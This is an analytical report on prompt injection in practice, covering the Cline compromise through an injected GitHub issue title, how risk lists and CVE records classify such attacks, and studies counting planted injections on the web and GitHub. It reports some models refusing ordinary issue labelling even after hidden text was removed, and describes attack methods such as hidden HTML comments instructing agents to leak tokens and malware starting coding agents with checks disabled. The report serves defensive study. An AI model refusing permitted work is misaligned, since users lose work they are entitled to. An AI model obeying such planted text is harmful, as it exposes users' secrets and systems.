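The best evidence for the missing step comes from Michael Bargury, who had demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), he searched a public archive of GitHub activity using Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An unknown account, whose name imitated one of GitHub's own services, had opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January with an injection in the title. The account closed the issue about five minutes later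 and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the next few days.

Khan did not know about the issue, but he found other signs. Several of Cline's nightly builds had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, and the failures matched those caused by a tool he had published for testing attacks on build caches. It looked to him as if somebody had tampered with the cache, possibly using his tool, but he could not tell whether they had got in through the issue workflow.

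| Date | Event | Days after 21 December | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow | 0 | Confirmed by Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | 11 | Confirmed by Cline |
| 2 January | Khan's tests are visible on GitHub | 12 | Archive; Khan confirmed that his copy was public |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injection | 38 | Archive, recovered by Bargury |
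| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in an unusual way | 41–44 | Khan's reading of the build records |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflow | 50 | Confirmed by Cline |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes the bad release | 58 | Confirmed by Cline |

The sequence of events makes it very likely that the injection led to the theft. The injection appeared in the right place, the cache showed signs of tampering within days, somebody claimed to have the credentials, and a token that Cline had failed to cancel was used. However, neither Khan's nor Bargury's account includes a record of Claude running the attacker's program in Cline's repository or of the credentials leaving it.

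It is less certain that the thief also published the bad release. Bargury attributed both acts to the same account with high confidence. A draft of his report, preserved in his *Claude Code transcript* (2026), had left open whether a third party obtained the stolen tokens and published the release. The published version does not explain what settled the question. Anyone who gets a copy of a stolen token can use it, and the release came from Cline's own npm account.

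### Whether the attacker copied Khan's tests

Khan had made his copy of Cline's repository public, so from 2 January anyone could see his test issues, including the injections. The unknown account's issue appeared 26 days later, 12 days before Khan published his article. Bargury inferred that the attacker had probably been watching Khan's activity on GitHub.

The wording supports this, because the issue on Cline's repository contained a request for a helper program with the same invented name that Khan had used in his tests. Two people might independently think of asking an agent to install something, but they would be unlikely to choose the same name for it.

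The attacker may also have found the flaw independently and borrowed only Khan's wording. Cline's workflow file was public, and in December 2025 the security company Aikido had described the same type of mistake in other projects. But copying is the simpler explanation, and it weakens the case against public disclosure here, because withholding the article would not have prevented a theft that had probably already happened. The leak that mattered was Khan's test repository, which he could have made private.

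Khan's article may still have prompted someone to use the npm token before Cline noticed it, but nobody has established this. The release came eight days after the article, when Cline had already replaced the credentials for its editor extensions and only the npm token still worked.

### What the bad release did

The release put an AI agent on people's computers without their permission. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), a copy of the official advisory in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity as low. Cline's program was identical to the previous version, and its extensions for code editors were unaffected. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that anyone had accessed users' data.

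Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install because it can run commands and read the whole disk, and he warned that its background service would give an attacker lasting access. But Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, pointed out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the bad release neither installed nor started that service. Plate thought the attack was closer to a prank and saw no need for users to replace their passwords, though Snyk, another security company, advised them to. Plate's account of the practical effect is more convincing, because a program that is not running cannot give anyone access.

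The 4,000 figure counts downloads, which may include repeat installations by one person and downloads by automated systems. It is close to the package's ordinary traffic over eight hours, which was about 4,650 downloads based on Plate's count of 418,545 in the 30 days to 17 February. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the script ran on at least some machines.

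The result could have been much worse. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that the exposed credentials could also publish Cline's VS Code extension, which has far more users and often updates itself. If the thief got those credentials during the failed builds, the credentials worked for another six to nine days. Cline's audit found no unauthorized version of the extension, so the thief apparently passed up a chance to reach millions of computers.

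According to Snyk, in August 2025 malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, used install scripts to start developers' own coding agents with their safety checks turned off. The agents then searched the computers for credentials to steal. The malware was already running and instructed the agents directly, so this was not an indirect prompt injection, but whoever published the false version of Cline could have used the same script.

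Investigators doubt that the attacker was a criminal, partly because the payload was harmless. SafeDep thought the release looked like a proof of concept. Bargury found that the account had also attacked a test repository where the software company New Relic had invited bug hunters to look for flaws, and he concluded that the account's owner was probably a bug hunter too. Snyk quoted another researcher, Yuval Zacharia, who suggested a more sinister reason for choosing OpenClaw. An attacker who could send prompts to the agent would not need custom malware, because the agent would carry out instructions in plain language. Nobody has reported such prompts, and they could not have reached the agent without the background service.

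The Cline compromise went beyond research, whatever the motive. Cline had not invited people to test its repository, as New Relic had. Someone took Cline's credentials, and someone used them to install unwanted software on strangers' computers. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists the release as malicious, although Cline called the payload benign. If the investigators are right about the injection, this was exploitation with victims, though the known harm to each was small.

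### The older weaknesses behind the attack

Prompt injection got the attacker into Cline's build pipeline, but ordinary security mistakes determined how far the attack could go. The workflow that answered strangers' messages shared a cache with the one that published software. GitHub had also changed its cache rules in November 2025, which let an attacker replace cached files within minutes. Khan says this was much harder before the change.

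The nightly credentials were as powerful as the ones for ordinary releases. Cline could have limited the damage by publishing its nightly versions under a separate name and account. It had already adopted a safer publishing method that uses short-lived credentials, but as Plate noticed, it had not turned off the older method, which accepted long-lived tokens. Turning off the older method or deleting the right token on 9 February would have made the stolen npm token useless. Replying to Khan's report in January would probably have prevented the theft.

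Attackers had used weaknesses like these before projects put agents in their pipelines. In December 2024, attackers exploited a badly configured GitHub workflow at Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, and published malicious versions of its package. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, sees the same pattern in both cases, except that the attacker got into Cline with a sentence in ordinary language. Cline's agent made the attack easier to start, because the attacker needed only a GitHub account and an issue title.

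On 9 February, Cline removed the agent that answered issues and stopped using the shared cache in its publishing workflows. After the bad release, it moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials. Only removing the agent addressed the injection itself, because the other two changes would not have stopped the agent from following instructions in a stranger's issue title.

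## How risk lists, weakness classes and CVE records treated the attack

Public databases list Cline's bad release as an unauthorised publication and as malicious code. Neither title mentions prompt injection, so a search for the attack would probably miss a case that very likely began with it. Risk lists have the opposite bias, because their editors gave prompt injection a prominent place more than two years before the Cline compromise, when almost all the evidence came from researchers' tests. Both kinds of record can mislead someone testing the deployment claim.

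### What the risk lists had to go on

OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2023 and ranked prompt injection first. It did so again in the 2025 edition, published in November 2024. Contributors chose and ranked the entries by discussion and voting, not by counting incidents.

The evidence available by August 2023 included the attacks on Bing Chat and ChatGPT's plugins, and a CVE record from April 2023, CVE-2023-29374, for a flaw in LangChain. A LangChain component had a model write code to solve maths problems and then ran whatever the model wrote, so an injection could run an attacker's program. But no indirect injection was publicly known to have robbed a real user.

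MITRE added prompt injection to ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, in October 2023, with separate entries for the direct and indirect forms. ATLAS has since begun to mark the maturity of each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in an academic setting, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realised" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident. Greshake's mock application would justify "feasible", EchoLeak would justify "demonstrated", and a confirmed injection at Cline would justify "realised". Unlike a ranking, the marks separate research from real attacks. However, one real incident is enough for the highest mark, so the marks don't show whether an attack is common.

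The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included indirect prompt injection in the January 2024 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy of attacks on AI. It kept the attack in the March 2025 edition and added material on agents. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. Because the taxonomy is meant to provide a common vocabulary, published research is enough to include an attack.

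| Listing | Date | Best public evidence of indirect injection at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, first Top 10 | August 2023 | Attacks on Bing Chat; a test theft of email through ChatGPT's plugins |
| MITRE, ATLAS | October 2023 | The same |
| NIST, taxonomy | January 2024 | Also a test theft from Google Bard |
| OWASP, 2025 edition; MITRE, CWE-1427 | November 2024 | Also test thefts from Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, and files deleted through Claude computer use |
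| NIST, revised taxonomy | March 2025 | Much the same; EchoLeak was still private |

The listings are not independent. MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 cites both OWASP's list and the paper by Greshake and colleagues, and NIST also drew on that paper. Citing them all as proof that the threat is real therefore counts some of the same research several times.

### Whether to list an attack before anyone uses it

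The main reason to list an attack early is that makers have to decide what an assistant can read and do before they sell it, and those decisions are hard to reverse. OpenAI, for example, took about eight months to act on the image leak in ChatGPT. Evidence of observed attacks would also have been difficult to wait for, because it is hard to collect. A victim of ShadowLeak would have seen nothing unusual.

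The early listings also directed makers to a problem that has lasted. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the AI security company Pillar Security. Fogel said in June 2026 that the problem remained unsolved at a fundamental level. He thought it had become more dangerous, because an injection that once produced a bad answer can now make an agent take a series of actions.

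The case for waiting is that security teams have limited time and most known flaws never harm them. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, found that attackers began exploiting roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days in the first half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, that number had stayed steady even as new records increased. A third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites. A team that spent most of its time on prompt injection because OWASP ranks it first could easily neglect flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

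The case for listing an attack early is stronger for people who design assistants than for administrators deciding which update to install first. OWASP, MITRE and NIST were right to list prompt injection early, because their lists gave developers a reason to limit an assistant's access while that was still easy to do. But first place on OWASP's list is an expert judgement about importance, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

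### How a report becomes a CVE record

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the maker. If the maker is a CVE Numbering Authority, it can reserve an identifier and publish the record when the fix is ready. Otherwise, the researcher or the project can ask another authority. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* shows ten prompt-injection records from 2026. GitLab, Amazon, Microsoft, HCL and the Eclipse Foundation issued six for their own products, GitHub issued two for small open-source projects, and VulnCheck issued two for other makers' products.

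One of GitHub's records, CVE-2026-44246, describes a mistake much like Cline's. The maintainers of nnU-Net, an image analysis program, had set up a workflow in which Claude read every new issue and could run commands, so anyone with a GitHub account could try to take control of Claude by opening an issue. GitHub reserved the identifier on 5 May 2026 and published the record on 12 May, when a fixed version was available. The record lists the likely damage as low because the agent had permission to comment on issues and change their labels. That rating may be fair for nnU-Net, but Cline's case shows that the damage from such a workflow can depend on what else uses the same build pipeline.

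A CVE record can take much longer to appear when the maker does not issue it. Noma Security found a flaw in Context7, a service that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. An attacker could add instructions to what the service supplied, and an agent that asked for documentation might then leak credentials or delete files. The flaw became public on 5 March 2026. VulnCheck published a CVE record for it on 18 August, 166 days later. A chart of CVE records by date would therefore place such a flaw months after it became public.

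Flaws in cloud services have often received no CVE record. A record is most useful to customers who need to know whether they run an affected version and which update to install. Customers of a hosted service have no version to check, and the maker can fix the service for everyone at once. Many makers therefore saw no reason to publish a record.

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would begin publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not have to do anything. EchoLeak got its record under this policy. Radware and Noma named no CVE for ShadowLeak and ForcedLeak, comparable flaws in services run by OpenAI and Salesforce respectively. Differences in CVE counts between Microsoft and OpenAI therefore largely reflect their publishing policies. Microsoft also uses its own severity rating to decide which flaws are critical, and that rating can differ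 from the CVSS score, as it did for SearchLeak.

Some makers treat prompt injection by itself as outside the scope of their security programmes. One reason is that when a model follows a bad instruction, there is no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI took a similar view when it closed Rehberger's report of false memories as a "Model Safety Issue". Many injections also affect only the person who typed them, and Microsoft's reward programme for Copilot excludes injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Makers may also consider the behaviour part of the design, as Slack did when it defended letting Slack AI search public channels.

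These reasons are sound when a user gets a chatbot to talk like a pirate, but much weaker when a stranger's text controls an assistant that has somebody else's access. The victim is harmed even if no line of code is faulty, and Microsoft and OpenAI both fixed their products after researchers showed them a data theft from start to finish. A maker is therefore more likely to accept a report about stolen data than one about a model following the wrong instructions. The resulting record may describe the theft and leave out the injection.

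### CWE-1427 and the records filed elsewhere

MITRE published CWE-1427, its weakness class for prompt injection, in November 2024, about 20 months after the earliest suggestion. Contributors sent MITRE suggestions in March and August 2023, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the formal submission in June 2024, according to the history reproduced on the CWE-1427 page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

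MITRE placed CWE-1427 under CWE-77, command injection, an older class for programs that build a command from outside text without neutralising the parts that change its meaning. The placement is reasonable, since in both cases an attacker gets data treated as an instruction. An authority can therefore correctly file a prompt injection under CWE-77, though that label is less specific than CWE-1427.

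The older class rests on the assumption that a program can recognise the dangerous parts of its input, which fits prompt injection poorly. In MITRE's example, a chatbot compares two CWE entries, and an attacker adds an instruction to one of the entry numbers. The developer fixes the flaw by rejecting anything not formatted as an entry number, which works because the application needs nothing else from the user. An assistant that summarises email cannot reject ordinary sentences, and an injection can consist entirely of them. MITRE nevertheless rates cleaning user input as highly effective, which seems too optimistic for most of the assistants that researchers have successfully attacked.

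Few vulnerability records cite the weakness class for prompt injection. GCVE linked 19 records to it in mid-October 2026, CIRCL linked 29 in mid-November, and vuln.today's page for the class listed 17 later that month. For comparison, VulnCheck alone issued more than 8,300 records of all kinds in the 180 days to mid-November.

Some of the difference between the October and November counts is real growth. Vuln.today lists several new records from that period, including one for OpenHuman, a desktop assistant that connects to Gmail, Slack and Notion. OpenHuman checked these accounts in the background, every 20 minutes by default, and its approval step treated background actions as already approved. A stranger's message could therefore make it send email or post messages without any action by the user or a request for permission. According to a related record, OpenHuman's injection detector screened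 only messages from the user, so it did not check the incoming messages that an indirect attacker would use.

But growth cannot explain why vuln.today has the lowest count despite having the latest date. It lists no critical flaws in the class, whereas GCVE includes one, scored 9.8, in a calculator that agents can use as a tool. That flaw's record lists both code injection and CWE-1427, so vuln.today may count each record under only one class.

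At least one record appears to be in the class by mistake. CVE-2026-106020 concerns building-control software from Johnson Controls. According to vuln.today, an attacker who already has high privileges on the computer can make the software load the wrong file. The description doesn't mention a language model. The usual class for this weakness is CWE-427, so somebody probably typed an extra digit. This one record makes up about 6% of those vuln.today lists in the class.

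The prompt injections that a search for CWE-1427 misses matter more. They include EchoLeak, the best-known one in an office assistant, and CVE-2025-53773, a GitHub Copilot flaw that let Rehberger run programs and one of the most serious in a coding agent. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak describes it as "AI command injection", and its record for the Copilot flaw uses CWE-77, the ordinary class for command injection. Microsoft does sometimes use the new class. In August 2026 it filed a flaw in its Edge browser for iPhones under CWE-1427, which identifies the cause, but described the attack only as "spoofing". The two earlier records gave the effect but filed the cause under an older name.

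GitLab had used the class more informatively in one of the early records, in February 2025. According to GCVE, CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to take the contents of a private issue. The record includes the class, the method and the loss, so a researcher searching for any of the three would find it more easily than most of the Copilot records.

### What researchers found by reading the records

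Because the labels are unreliable, two groups of researchers read the records themselves.

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. These are GitHub's notices about flaws in open-source packages, and they often have CVE identifiers. The researchers searched for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", checked what each of the 133 affected packages did, and excluded 35 advisories for packages that had little to do with language models. They drew 100 of the remaining 260 at random, and two of the researchers assigned each one to the categories in OWASP's 2025 list. An advisory could belong to several categories.

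Prompt injection was involved in 18 of the 100 sampled advisories, so its true share of the 260 could plausibly be from about 12% to 24%. The most common category was supply chain, with 44 advisories, followed by "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too much freedom or too many permissions, with 20. Prompt injection, OWASP's top-ranked risk, was therefore third in the sample. This does not show that OWASP ranked it wrongly, because Shifat and colleagues looked at software packages, where supply-chain flaws are easy to find, and their supply-chain category included weaknesses in plugins and surrounding services.

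At least 13 of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved excessive agency or careless handling of the model's output. In a typical case, the attacker's text influenced what the model sent to a tool, the application passed it on unchecked, and the tool ran it as a command. Ordinary programming mistakes made the injection dangerous, as they did at Cline.

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness in the code. Across all 295 advisories, the most common classes were code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of data, all of which are much older than language models. For the prompt-injection advisories, the most common was CWE-77, command injection. This helps developers because existing tools and habits can catch many of these mistakes. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection itself, because the researchers counted labels that others had attached to the advisories,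 and any prompt injection filed as command injection would be counted that way. CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, was only two months old when the study period began. The researchers likewise conclude that the labels capture defects in code but not the model's part in an attack.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asking whether an attack could work without the model doing anything. Starting from 230 open-source AI components listed on huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software, they found 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities in three public databases. Five researchers reviewed the records and traced how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation. They kept 116 in a dataset called LiLCVE, and the model was necessary to the attack in only 41 of these.

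Ma and colleagues explain the distinction with examples that include a flaw in Transformers, a popular library for running language models. An attacker can prepare a model file that runs a program when somebody loads it. The library is central to AI, but the attack is over before the model processes any text. The LangChain maths flaw falls into the other category because the attacker needs the model to write the harmful code.

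In 20 of the 41 cases, the application ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model selected a tool or supplied its input. The remaining seven arose when software displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical in severity, a larger share than in any of the comparison groups. This is probably partly because any flaw that lets a stranger run code on a server scores highly, whether or not a model is involved.

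Some of the 41 vulnerabilities need an attacker who types into the application directly, and some may depend on the model's output in ways that few people would call injection, so the figure is not a count of indirect prompt injections. The researchers also excluded cases with too little evidence. Searching by product name can still be very misleading, since only 1.4% of the vulnerabilities they collected required the model to take part. By their count, an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities in AI software contained just 11 such cases.

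The figures of 18% and 1.4% are compatible because the studies used different samples. Shifat and colleagues started with advisories that mentioned language models and checked whether prompt injection played a part, while Ma and colleagues started with every flaw in their chosen components. Both studies cover open-source software, so they mostly exclude hosted assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT, where researchers have demonstrated some of the most valuable thefts.

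### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* held 1,401 entries in 2025 and lists the related CWE for each entry that has one. A prompt injection entry in this catalog would be much stronger evidence for the strong form of the deployment claim than any number of ordinary CVE records.

The catalogue does not seem to include a prompt injection flaw. None of the 17 flaws that vuln.today listed under CWE-1427 in late November 2026 was in it. That check would miss a prompt injection filed under another class. Attackers were clearly interested in AI products during 2026, but the flaws known to have put such products in the catalogue were conventional.

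In March, CISA added a code injection flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). It added another Langflow flaw in August. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that an attacker without an account could combine several of Langflow's functions to run code. The attacker sent requests to the server and did not need prompt injection.

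The May entry was for LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies connect their software to language models. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attackers exploited the flaw within days of its publication. It was an SQL injection flaw. LiteLLM's developers had not passed access keys to the database as parameters, the standard fix for SQL injection, which has no equivalent in language models. Because criminals could break into AI infrastructure with a technique from the 1990s, they had less reason to work out how to get an email past Microsoft's classifier.

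In September, CISA added seven more exploited flaws, including ones in LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra and the web framework Starlette. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents them as part of a rise in attacks on AI infrastructure. These products run or connect AI systems, but none of them is an assistant that reads a person's mail.

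The catalogue would probably miss some prompt injections even if criminals were using them. CISA requires each entry to have a CVE identifier, which many cloud flaws lack. It also requires a clear remedy, such as an update, because the catalogue's formal purpose is to tell US federal agencies what to fix and by when. If criminals had used EchoLeak before Microsoft repaired it, agencies would have had nothing to install after the repair. Beardsley, who once ran the catalogue for CISA, warns more generally in *KEVology* that people misread it as a simple list of things to patch.

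A catalogue entry can also describe the result of an injection without recording the injection itself. In March, CISA added the security scanner Trivy to the catalogue under "embedded malicious code", the class for tampered software. A compromise like Cline's would fit the same class, and its entry would be correct even if it didn't mention the injection.

### What CVE counts can and cannot measure

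A CVE record for a prompt injection is good evidence that a particular product had a flaw, especially if the maker issued the record itself. The records support the weak form of the deployment claim by showing acknowledged flaws in products from Microsoft, GitLab and Amazon, and in many small projects whose agents could run commands. The number of records is also a minimum for the number of flaws, because somebody had to find each flaw, report it and convince an authority that it qualified.

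The number of CVE records is a poor measure of how many flaws exist. The Eclipse Foundation published two records on the same day in June 2026 for its programming tool Theia, because instructions could enter through file names or template files. One new version fixed both. EchoLeak got a single record, although the attack got past a classifier, a link filter and a list of permitted sites. Amazon published two records 22 days apart for ways around the same kind of approval step in its agent tools. These five records could be counted as three flaws, one for each case, or as seven, if each entry route and each bypass is counted separately.

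Average severity is not much better, because authorities use different versions of CVSS. VulnCheck scored the Context7 flaw 9.0 (critical) under version 3.1 but 6.4 (medium) under version 4.0. Version 4.0 separates damage to the vulnerable product from damage to other systems, and all the damage in this case was to the computers of people whose agents used Context7.

Trends over time are especially hard to interpret. Microsoft's decision to publish records for cloud flaws would have raised the count after June 2024 even if its products had not changed. The number of records citing CWE-1427 would also have risen without any change in products, because nobody could cite it before November 2024 and authorities are still learning to use it. An increase from 19 records to 29 within about a month may reflect more agents with dangerous permissions, more people examining them or better labelling.

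CVE counts cannot measure attacks. CISA adds an exploitation field to many records, but often completes it too early for it to be a reliable sign of attacks. Of the ten records GCVE displays in full, eight have "none" in this field, one has "poc" (a proof of concept exists), and one has no entry. CISA made its entry for one of Amazon's flaws 14 minutes after Amazon published the record, which left almost no time for anyone to look for attacks. To find out whether criminals use prompt injection, researchers have to search web pages, email and code for planted instructions.

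## How often hostile injections are found, and how well they work

In 2026 researchers searched more than a billion web addresses and 142.7 million GitHub posts for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found thousands, but only about thirty tried to steal data or secrets. Security companies also published alarming examples of hostile pages and criminal tools, but they usually gave no totals and mostly gave no evidence that an attack had worked.

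### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed count of injections on web pages. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Tutorials and news articles contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling similar cases in groups and inspecting the rest individually. They confirmed 12,075 injections in the archive, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

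The archive contained about 10 injections per million addresses, or 8 affected pages per million. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives the rate as roughly 13 per million, the result of dividing all 15,387 confirmed injections by the 1.2 billion addresses. But 3,312 of those injections came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. The researchers had searched both for typical injection phrases, so those injections cannot count towards a rate for the archive.

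Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to extract information. Nine targeted only the developer's instructions, and four targeted other secrets. Even if all 13 had come from the archive, that would be one for every 92 million addresses.

The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by telling them to produce random numbers or nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, but the main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk. Site operators had planted 81% of the injections in the archive. An operator who feeds nonsense to a bot copying his articles probably sees it as self-defence. A smaller group of 157 contained destructive commands, such as orders to delete files or database tables.

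The clearest attempts to deceive were the 1,521 injections meant to manipulate reputations. Many were instructions for an AI system to promote a product or write only positive reviews, and 48 promoted a job candidate. The people who wrote them wanted better publicity, and their methods were crude.

54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common appeared 3,504 times. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, in about October 2024, 66% already contained an injection. Anthropic released computer use that same month, which means many of these injections predate the agents that could do serious damage by following them.

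Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It scanned several monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, instructions for better summaries, promotion of businesses, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading.

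Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count for either month, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also did not say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size. The rise justifies repeating the scan, but it is weak evidence of a wave of attacks.

Among the malicious cases, Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and the one it shows was a website author's experiment. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones that used the data-theft methods researchers had published in 2025. Attackers had apparently not copied that research on any scale, at least on the public web. Google expects this to change as agents become more valuable targets and attacks become easier to carry out.

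### Attacks on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo measured how often people try to attack coding agents through issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub.

Nakibly and Babo first searched for phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues had. In one month of posts, this search and some automatic filtering left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from programmers discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for hidden text instead. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes in a post's source text, but most agents receive them with the rest of the post, so an attacker can use one to show an agent something that the project's maintainers will not see.

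The researchers collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items from a public archive, including comments, going back to August 2025. About 4.9 million of the 142.7 million items contained hidden text. Two AI models narrowed these down to 13,141. Of those, 7,890 were excluded because their hidden text came from the projects' own templates. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand.

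Researchers found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI systems, or 16 per million. Two thirds were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or 0.3 per million.

| What the researchers counted | Number found | Searched | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: injections of any kind | 12,075 | 1.2 billion addresses | 10 |
| Web: attempts to extract information | 13 at most | 1.2 billion addresses | 0.01 at most |
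| GitHub: hidden text for AI systems | 2,281 | 142.7 million items | 16 |
| GitHub: attacks | 43 | 142.7 million items | 0.3 |
| GitHub: attempts to steal secrets | 19 | 142.7 million items | 0.13 |

Attempts to steal secrets were at least 12 times as frequent on GitHub as attempts to extract information on the web. The two searches used different methods, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a higher rate on GitHub makes sense given what coding agents can access.

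Résumés seem to contain far more injections than either. Nakibly and Babo cite another group's finding of hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, or 10,000 per million. A job applicant can guess that an AI system may read his résumé, and he knows what he wants it to do. Someone writing a web page usually doesn't know which assistants will visit it or what they can do.

Nineteen of the 43 attacks found on GitHub tried to steal secrets from the agent's environment. Sixteen tried to make the agent do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to falsify its verdict, for instance by telling it that somebody had already reviewed an issue. Eleven of the 43 came from a single account, which posted the same bait in its own repositories on one day. The bait told any agent working on the issue to follow the account and star all of its projects.

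The attacks were also concentrated on prominent projects. Nineteen targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and four of those were aimed at Google's command-line coding agent. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's workflow first. In one of these, an ordinary-looking bug report contained a hidden instruction for the agent that looks for duplicate issues, telling it to copy an access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. The average of one attack in 3.3 million items is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a well-known project with an agent that reads every new issue.

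Some of the attackers may have been researchers, as the Cline attacker may have been. Six attacks would have sent data to services that security researchers often use to show that an attack has worked. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years, so they were mostly not throwaways. Nakibly and Babo count such cases as attacks because the same services could receive real secrets. That makes sense from the victim's point of view, but it means that criminals probably didn't carry out all 43 attacks in the sample.

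Hidden text for AI systems rose from 7.0 items per million in June to 15.4 in September, but the number of attacks did not rise. There were 15 attacks in June, including the 11 bait issues, then 5, 8 and 4 in the next three months. These numbers are too small to show a decline, but they don't show the growth that Google reported on the web a few months earlier.

### How often models followed the planted text

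Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different web injections by asking 13 models to summarise the page each injection came from. They supplied each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and checked every answer by hand. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

The rate varied widely by model and page format. Small models given plain text followed the injection in about 24 of 300 runs (8%). The commercial models of undisclosed size followed it in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%) across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a sentence was hidden.

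The low rates for the other formats partly reflect errors rather than resistance to the injection. About 20% of runs with the page's full code and 26% of runs with the complete server response ended in an error instead of a summary, usually because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and then followed it.

Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 GitHub attacks on five models from 2026. They set up each model as the kind of agent the attack targeted, such as one that labels new issues. The agent's tools were fake, so the researchers could record the commands it requested without running them. They also ran each test with the HTML comments removed, and counted an attack as successful only if the model took the attacker's action with the comments but not without them.

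Three versions of Claude and the larger of two OpenAI models followed none of the attacks. The fifth model, OpenAI's smaller and faster gpt-5.6-luna, followed eight, or 19%. It followed four of the eight attacks meant to forge a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. In one test it contacted the attacker's server and printed details of its environment.

These rates are rough because each model faced only 43 attacks, once each. The small model's true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 33%, and a model that resisted all 43 might still follow up to about 7% of similar attacks. The researchers also wrote their own short instructions for the agents, and a project's real instructions could make an agent safer or more vulnerable. The small model's result still matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a fast, cheap model.

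Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 tests and Claude Sonnet in 16, which stopped the attack but also left the issue unlabelled. In some cases the models refused even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

The web and GitHub results are not directly comparable, because many of the web injections contained nonsensical requests and targeted no particular system, while several of the GitHub attacks were written for one specific agent. The researchers didn't improve the injections in either experiment, so the rates describe what people had already planted, not what a determined attacker could achieve. In a laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint, described in Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, a hidden instruction took control of a single email summariser without safeguards every time. That result is a fair warning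 to anyone who builds such a system, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed against products with defences.

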